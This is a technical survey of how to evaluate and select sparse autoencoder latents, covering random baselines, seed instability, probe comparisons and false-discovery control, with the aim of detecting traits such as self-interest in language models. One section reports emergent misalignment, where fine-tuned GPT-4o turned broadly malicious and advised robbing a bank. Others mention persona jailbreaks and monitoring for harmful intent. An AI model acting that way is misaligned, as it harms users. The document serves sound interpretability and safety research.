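Public SAEs differ in how much the dominant direction inflates their scores. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the unexplained share of variance is nearly the same with and without that direction. For Qwen Scope, the unexplained share is typically about 99 times larger without the direction, although dropping the most extreme 0.8% of activations removes almost all of the difference.

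## Comparing sparse autoencoders with random and simpler baselines

Researchers check how much of an SAE's score depends on what it has learned about the model by repeating the test on an SAE with random parts, on a model with random weights, or with a simpler tool such as a linear probe.

### Artificial data with known features

On artificial data, researchers know which features an SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, and gave every feature its own random direction. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

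When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovering them was possible.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. As mentioned earlier, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features in this version. TopK recovered 43% with the same explained variance (71%). At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without learning the rest.

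TopK also came closest to the true features on SynthSAEBench, where the artificial features are correlated. At an L0 of 20, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the other designs. This is weak evidence for preferring TopK on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues found no similar advantage on real models, and massive activations disturb TopK more than the other designs.

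### Freezing part of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. They used three versions:

- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but training may move each of them as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
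- A *frozen encoder* scores each latent with random weights. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder directions.

The soft-frozen version came from the observation that after 5% of the steps in ordinary training, when most of its decoder directions had barely moved, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

Besides explained variance and label scores, the comparison used two tests from SAEBench. The first, sparse probing, measures how well single latents detect a concept, such as a profession, a programming language or a news topic. The researcher finds the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

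The other test, RAVEL, measures causal editing. For example, when the model processes a sentence about Paris, the researcher encodes the activation for "Paris" with the SAE, replaces the values of some latents with their values for "Tokyo", and puts the decoded result back into the residual stream. A trained mask selects the latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target attribute with success at preserving the others, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

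These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

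The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on label scoring, and the soft-frozen one averaged 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

### How random the baselines are

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all of these. The probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder, while the figures for variance and editing belong to the soft-frozen one, which can still learn a good deal. At its limit, a soft-frozen direction d is:

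d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can point u almost straight at the feature. This gives d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a latent that matches it partly can still be useful for editing.

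The versions without this freedom do clearly worse. In the single-run results for JumpReLU, the frozen decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the frozen encoder 0.60, against 0.85 with full training. On RAVEL, the frozen BatchTopK versions scored 0.57–0.63 at the higher L0 values, against 0.72–0.74 with full training. An edit with no effect scores about 0.5. Measured from that baseline using three-run averages, the frozen decoder's improvement was only about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's.

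Even the frozen decoder is only partly random, because its directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly instead, it explained 0.43 of the variance rather than 0.57. Its encoder was also trained freely, and sparse probing uses only the encoder's output. Its probing score therefore shows that latents can pick out concepts without learned decoder directions, but not that random latents can do so equally well. The frozen encoder, which scored 0.64, is a better test of whether random latents can.

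Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining cases may be real ties, or the differences may be too small to detect with three runs per version. At two of the three layers, every version, including the fully trained SAE, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL, the editing benchmark, so the near-ties there mostly reflect poor editing by all versions.

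The results therefore don't show that SAEs are no better than chance, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not SAEs as such. That criticism largely holds. Their stricter soft-frozen decoder, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, limits a latent to a similarity of roughly 0.3 with most features, but it still scored 0.68 on RAVEL. The trained mask can select many latents at once, so latents that are individually far from any feature can produce a good edit together. A high RAVEL score for a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that its "altruism" latent represents altruism. A high average label score is also poor evidence, since an SAE with mostly random directions gets nearly the same score.

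To test a latent for a trait, researchers should compare the best latent from the ordinary SAE with the best latent from a frozen SAE trained on the same data. Suppose the ordinary SAE's best latent separates selfish from unselfish choices with 70% accuracy. If the same search on the frozen SAE finds a latent with 69% accuracy, the 70% result provides little evidence about what the ordinary SAE has learned.

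### SAEs on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, some had every weight randomised, and some were the models before any training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the same token never produced the same input twice.

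In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of 100 latents per SAE were about as good for the random copies as for the trained model, and reconstruction was also similar. Only the control with random inputs scored close to chance. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained model, and earlier work on a one-layer transformer had also found a clear difference.

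This is likely because the activations of a network with random weights still identify the input word, as the untrained baseline for linear probes also showed. An SAE trained on such a network can learn a latent for the word "selfish", and a latent active on a single word is easy to label.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained models from random copies. For each latent, they took the passages with the strongest activations and used entropy to measure how widely the activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that is active only on "selfish" has an entropy of zero, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Average entropy stayed low in the random copies but rose from early to later layers in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features.

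A supposed trait latent with low entropy may detect only one word. High entropy is less informative, because latents in the control with random inputs had high entropy at every layer despite being meaningless. A more direct check is to search for the trait in an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights. If that search finds a latent that separates the selfish and unselfish examples as well as the original does, the words in the examples are enough to explain the result.

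Language may be an unusually easy test for SAEs, since many of its concepts have their own words. Heap and colleagues point to work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. No single token marks a knight fork, so a network has to compute it from the position. A disposition such as self-interest arguably also has to be computed from context, rather than read from a single word like "selfish". If so, an SAE trained on a random model should do badly at finding it, provided that the wording of the examples doesn't reveal it.

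### Disagreement between training runs

If an SAE recovers the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same data should recover them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

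Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained with different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Unmatched latents had lower label scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE activated on short groups of characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore lack an interpretable latent that another run would have found, and a researcher who finds no altruism latent may have found one with a different random seed.

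The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

The disagreement can look larger than it is when several features occupy a small subspace. Suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace, but no latent in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so the two SAEs share no latents by the 0.7 rule.

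Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, produced this situation in artificial data, where SAEs reliably recovered the subspace of some features but divided it differently with each seed. The paper also estimates the probability that a latent in a real model will have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters.

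A researcher with a candidate trait latent should therefore look for it in several training runs. If it reappears, the seed didn't create it, though a confound in the text or the prompt format would reappear as well. If it doesn't, several latents in the other SAE may still cover the same subspace. The researcher can test this by measuring how much of the original direction lies in the span of the closest few latents.

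### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest reply to the evidence of instability. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume the linear representation hypothesis, that any one text uses at most K features, and that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that these features, which they call atomic features, are essentially the only efficient description. Any smaller dictionary that describes every representation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a text.

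Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word, "sidewalktree", for the pair. The word saves space until a tree appears alone. The person then needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have taken the same space.

Real SAEs are far too small to hold every feature, so the theory also has to predict what a small one learns. The *recovery principle* states that an SAE with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency p satisfies:

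p ≥ C × T(m)

T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers rarer features while keeping the common ones. The guarantee requires the right sparsity and a near-optimal SAE, and it is quite weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the square root of m. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guaranteed number.

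Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs. They used a cosine threshold of 0.7, as Paulo and Belrose did, but applied it only to the decoder directions. When they instead matched latents by when they were active, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

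They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, for example with and without material based on Wikipedia. Any two of these SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. At most 15% of those directions were shared between collections, with a median of 1%, so similar training data alone doesn't explain the agreement between the SAEs.

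The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a large enough SAE. In the Gemini model, an SAE with 512 latents had one for words beginning with "a" that was active on 96% of the test words beginning with "ab". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the best such latent was active on only 24% of them, because another latent had taken over the "ab" words. With 131,072 latents, the figure was 95% again. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. This supports the earlier finding that too low an L0 distorts latents, and it suggests that researchers should try a higher L0 before concluding that a general "selfishness" latent doesn't exist.

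These results conflict less with the instability between seeds than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues mostly followed the latents of a small dictionary into larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose compared whole dictionaries of 32,768 latents or more, which contain many rarer features. Common features were also more likely to persist in the embedding models and easier to recover in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. This is a practical problem for trait researchers, who are often looking for something rare.

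Another important limitation is that the tests used an embedding model, which gives one vector for a whole text. Most trait research uses the residual stream of a model that generates text, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step. With either kind of model, agreement between SAEs would show that a latent is stable but wouldn't show that its label is right. And if selfishness and talk of money always occurred together in the training text, the theory wouldn't guarantee separate latents for them, whatever the SAE's size.

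### SAE latents against plain probes

A researcher who wants to detect a trait could also skip the SAE and train a linear probe on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether a headline had made the front page.

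For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on the model's activations. To avoid crediting SAEs with wins due to chance, they imagined a researcher who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on test data. With SAE probes available, the researcher would have chosen one in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

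Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, since using a few meaningful latents should make overfitting less likely. They tested unbalanced classes, randomly flipped labels and training sets with as few as two examples. SAE probes gave no consistent benefit in any of these conditions.

They also did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. In one, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", didn't show this limitation. A latent labelled "selfish behaviour" could similarly be limited to English or to one kind of game.

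An earlier positive result for SAE probes seems to have depended on a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest value over the whole text instead of its value at the last token, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The SAE win rate dropped to 8.7% when they also gave the baseline access to the whole text, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Kantamneni and Engels report in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

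Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 post on a task closer to trait detection, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources. A linear probe was almost perfect on both kinds of data. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

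Part of the problem was the SAEs' training text, since further training on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also performed worse on new data than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information before anyone selected latents. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others.

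It is less clear what the comparison shows about the latents themselves. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even an SAE that perfectly split activations into human concepts might not produce better classifiers. A probe trained on labels learns whatever combination of concepts fits those labels, which may be what the task needs. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAE missed the right concept, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

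The evidence favours using a linear probe to monitor a model for self-interest. However, neither a good probe nor the failure of single latents is enough to establish whether the model has a self-interest feature.

Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by excluding those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small automated version, in which a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top one raised the AUC on changed data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the performance lost to the change in data. Keeping one latent didn't solve the problem in a third task either, because several were needed to represent the concept.

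SAEs were more useful for finding faults in datasets. In a task on telling human text from ChatGPT's, a latent for full stops had an AUC of 0.82, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The DeepMind team similarly found that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting. An SAE isn't essential for this, since Kantamneni and colleagues also found the full stops with ordinary logistic regression by looking at which tokens activated it most. But an SAE's labels make the search convenient, and a researcher with a new set of selfish and unselfish responses could start looking for confounds by listing the latents that separate them best.

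Wrong labels are the other case in which a latent may help. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in a standard set of grammar judgements. On sentences that three language models judged to be mislabelled, it was more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. It had no overall advantage, and SAE probes had no advantage when label errors were random. Still, a latent learned without labels can't have absorbed a judge's systematic mistakes, so it is a useful check when a trait probe and a judge agree.

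### Neurons and written descriptions

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons and showed that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. They then used gradients to estimate how much individual neurons contribute to an output, and traced circuits (the connected parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour) directly through the neurons.

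Neurons are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on an SAE's seed, dictionary size or L0. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison in which neurons separated geographical facts better than SAE latents did. Neurons are therefore an easy baseline for a trait study. If the best neuron predicts selfish choices as well as the best latent, the SAE has added little to that result.

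But a few neurons can account for an output even if each has several unrelated meanings, like the neuron that responds to both city names and date formats, so sparsity doesn't make a neuron's label reliable. MLP neurons also don't capture what attention adds to the residual stream, except where a later MLP responds to it. A trait that depends on who is speaking to whom could easily involve attention.

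Natural language autoencoders replace the list of latents with text. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description can express a motive that no single latent captures, but a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every statement in the description is true.

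## Choosing trait latents from thousands of candidates

A researcher looking for a self-interest latent starts with tens of thousands of candidates and can study only a few closely. Researchers usually shorten the list by running the SAE on selfish and unselfish responses, scoring each latent by how much its activity differs between the two, and keeping the highest scorers. Different scoring methods give very different rankings, and among so many latents some will score well by chance.

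### Ranking scores

Suppose there are 250 selfish and 250 unselfish responses. Here are four latents with invented numbers:

| Latent | Selfish responses | Unselfish responses | Difference in means | Cohen's d | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | always active, mean 52 | always active, mean 50 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| The word "keep" | value 1 in 90% | value 1 in 10% | 0.8 | 2.67 | 9 |
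| Taking credit | value 5 in 20% | value 5 in 2% | 0.9 | 0.60 | 10 |
| A rare surname | value 1 in three responses | never active | 0.01 | 0.16 | infinite |

Each score ranks a different latent first, and none ranks "taking credit" first, though it is the only latent here that has much to do with selfishness.

Ranking latents by difference in means favours those with large values. A background latent with activations around 50 can rank first with a difference of 2, even though that is small next to its standard deviation of 20. Latents that help reconstruct massive activations can easily have this pattern.

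Cohen's d removes the effect of scale by dividing the difference by the spread within the classes:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

s = √( [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the latent's mean activations in the two classes, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked latents by d and kept the top 100 as candidate reasoning features.

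The highest values of d go to latents that are active in nearly every example of one class and hardly any of the other. A latent for a recurring word is more likely to fit this pattern than a latent for a trait, since selfishness takes many forms and a latent may respond to only one of them. The AUC has the same bias. It is 0.90 for the "keep" latent and 0.59 for the "taking credit" latent. Ma and colleagues also tried the AUC and the frequency ratio and got consistent results. This is reassuring about the choice of score, but it doesn't rule out the bias, because a word typical of one class raises all three scores.

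The frequency ratio is the share of selfish responses in which a latent is active, divided by the share of unselfish responses in which it is active. Ranking by this ratio favours rare latents. If a latent is active in just three of the 500 responses, the chance that all three are selfish is about one in eight. Among a thousand such latents, about 125 would have an infinite ratio, so the researcher should require a minimum number of activations.

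Sparse regression scores latents jointly by training a logistic regression on all of them with an L1 penalty and ranking them by weight. When two latents are active on the same responses, the regression usually puts all the weight on the one with larger values, because a smaller weight on it has the same effect and incurs less penalty. The other gets a weight of zero, even if it represents selfishness just as well. A latent can also get a large weight because it cancels another latent's errors, as with the tilted probe for "cat".

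A researcher can skip the scores and search the labels for a word such as "selfish". This is quick, but the results depend on who wrote the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the labels for the public SAEs that *AxBench* (2025) used to compare steering methods. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, warns that existing labels usually describe latents poorly on kinds of text outside the SAE's training data, and writes new labels using the dataset under study. A search also misses every relevant latent with an unexpected label.

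None of these scores measures what happens when a researcher changes the latent. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) steered models with the top-ranked latents under four scores, including differences in mean and in frequency. Steering success levelled off or fell as they raised the number of latents from 100 to 1,500. They also built 32 sets by keeping the top 50 latents of a list and drawing another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets beat the original top 100, though the best of 32 noisy results will look good partly by luck.

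They attribute this to feature splitting, which leaves some latents for a concept high in the ranking and similar ones far down. When they ranked latents by mean difference, adding the neighbours of the top latents raised the success rate for removing toxic language from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B but had no effect in Gemma-2-2B. Choosing latents by their effect on the output can matter more. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) selects them this way and reports nearly three times the steering score that *AxBench* found for SAEs.

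### Pooling over tokens

To compute any of the activation scores, researchers must reduce a latent's per-token values to one number per response, usually the maximum or the mean. Suppose that in a 20-token response, one latent has the value 8 on "keep" and 0 elsewhere, while another has the value 1 on every token because the whole response has a grasping tone. The "keep" latent ranks first by maximum (8 to 1), but the tone latent ranks first by mean (1 to 0.4).

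Ma and colleagues chose the maximum because it keeps the strongest activation and is less sensitive to length and to repeated cues. Length still affects it, though. A latent with a 1% chance of activating on any token will activate at least once in 6% of 6-token responses and 18% of 20-token responses. In the careless contrast set described earlier, where unselfish responses were about three times as long, many irrelevant latents would look like markers of generosity. The mean has the opposite problem, since a single activation counts for less in a longer response.

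Ranking the latents both ways is worthwhile. If a latent is near the top only when ranked by the maximum, the researcher should check whether it is active on one particular word.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A researcher can also compare two versions of a model on the same prompts, instead of comparing two kinds of text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model malicious in general. For example, after GPT-4o learned to give wrong car maintenance advice, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

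Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and came from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They narrowed these down in five steps:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
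3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at the same strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that kept the incoherence score at or below 10%.
5. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, and found that subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

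The strongest of the ten, the "toxic persona" latent, had only the tenth-largest increase. None of the nine latents with larger increases made the final list, and the last of the ten ranked 573rd. A researcher who skipped the steering step and studied only the top few latents would have missed all ten.

In web text, the toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character and recommend illegal acts more often, but did not increase factual errors. Wang and colleagues also tested the latent on persona jailbreaks, which are prompts that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Its peak activation separated these from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The second comparison is better evidence for the "toxic persona" label because it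 shows that the latent responds to more than an attempt to break the rules.

The latent's activation also gave early warning of misalignment. It rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

This is much better evidence than a ranking alone, but the reported effects are probably somewhat inflated because the same 44 prompts were used to rank the latents, choose among them by steering, and measure the effects of those chosen. The increase in the latent's activation also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, but nine of the misaligned models had been used to produce the ranking. The latent was also active in models trained on subtly wrong advice, and these models had not been used in the ranking.

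The choice of prompts affects the shortlist too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent ranked 58th and three sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Two of the original ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

Fine-tuning a model for a trait also teaches it a topic and a style of answer, so latents for these will increase as well. A partial replication, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), picked ten latents related to misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that they also increased in a copy trained on good advice, though by less. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice from the same domain, so that changes common to both would cancel.

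Even so, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases in the four models had nothing to do with alignment, and the size of a latent's increase did not predict the effect of steering with it. Vetter and colleagues used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, and steering with 20% of them caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

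They also steered three of the models with 50 random latents from the same top 200. For each latent, they recorded the highest misalignment rate it produced while the model stayed coherent. This rate averaged 0.06–0.20% for the random latents and 2.2–4.6% for those chosen by label. So labels can help narrow a list even when individual labels are unreliable.

Searching only for latents whose activation increased would miss part of the change. OpenAI's 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the latent whose activation had fallen most represented the model's usual assistant persona. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. Its web examples looked like "instructional explanatory content", so searching latent labels for "kind" or "harmless" would not find it.

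To find latents for self-interest, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model to take the larger share of sums of money and another to split the same sums equally, then compare their latent activations on prompts that don't mention money. Greed might appear as lower activation of a fairness latent.

### Latents that pass by chance

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the error in a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at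 the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

A p-value is the probability that a latent unrelated to the trait would show a difference at least as large as the observed one. With 65,536 latents and a p-value threshold of 0.01, about 655 will pass even if none of them is related to the trait. A researcher who reports 700 "selfishness latents" at that threshold may have found very few that are related to selfishness.

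The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷

This keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%, but it makes real latents harder to find. With 250 independent responses in each class, a latent needs a d of about 0.44 to pass, compared with 0.23 at the uncorrected threshold of 0.01.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates some false discoveries and limits their expected share, called the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

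p₍ₖ₎ ≤ q × k / m

and then accepts the first k latents. Here q is the target rate. If q is 0.1 and 200 latents pass, the 200th p-value is at most 0.0003. About 20 unrelated latents would fall below that value by chance, which is 10% of 200.

The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain ways, but SAE latents are often correlated. A stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, allows any dependence, but with 65,536 latents its thresholds are about 12 times lower. Carlson prefers to estimate the dependence by resampling the data, and limits the chance of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k.

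Shuffling the labels also takes the dependence into account. As with probes, the shuffling should stay within each scenario:

1. Shuffle the labels among the versions of each scenario.
2. Recompute d for all 65,536 latents and record the largest absolute value.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.
4. Accept the latents whose d on the real labels is above that value.

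Using the maximum saves a lot of computing. A thousand shuffles can't give an individual latent a p-value below 0.001, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold would take at least 1.3 million shuffles.

Shuffling labels within each scenario preserves how often its responses are labeled selfish, so a latent that only detects a scenario scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The researcher can subtract each latent's average score over the shuffles before setting the cut-off, so that such a latent doesn't raise it for all the others. Shuffling doesn't work if every version of a scenario has the same label, because the labels then stay the same.

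### Selecting on one split and measuring on another

A correction helps to decide which latents to keep, but the scores of those latents will still be too high. If all 65,536 latents were unrelated to the trait and roughly independent, the best of them would still have a d of about 0.39 on 250 responses per class. Its expected d on new responses would be zero. A latent that is related to the trait loses less, because only the part of its score that came from chance disappears.

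Researchers should use one split of the data to choose the layer, the pooling, the score and the latents, and another to measure the chosen latents. All versions of a scenario should be in the same split. Guo and colleagues selected their candidates on 7,063 prompts, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each task, and measured every effect on a separate 1,755.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) goes further and splits its data into three parts, for training the SAE, labelling its latents and testing them. It labelled each latent in four SAEs for small Pythia models with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active. For the 150 latents in each SAE with the strongest association, it then used the third part to test whether removing a latent hurt predictions of its own token more than other predictions. This was true of 45% of the latents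 it could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were equally active.

The ranking was clearly informative, yet more than half of the selected latents failed the test. Some may have failed because the test was not sensitive enough. A single word is a much simpler target than a trait such as selfishness, so a researcher should not expect a higher success rate for the trait.

### Knockoffs

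Knockoffs control the false discovery rate by comparing each latent with a fake counterpart. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a version called Model-X knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences.

1. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation.
2. For each of these, a random generator produced a knockoff, a column of numbers with the same correlations with the other latents as the original has. The generator never saw the labels, so a knockoff can't carry information about sentiment beyond what the original latents already carry.
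3. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 columns.
4. Each latent j received the score Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, its own weight minus its knockoff's, ignoring signs.
5. The cut-off was the smallest t that satisfied this condition, with q set to 0.1:

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score at least t below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many useless latents score at least t above theirs.

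The cut-off was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. By the condition above, at most 11 latents can have scored below their knockoffs by that margin, so at least some of the 129 very probably carry information about sentiment.

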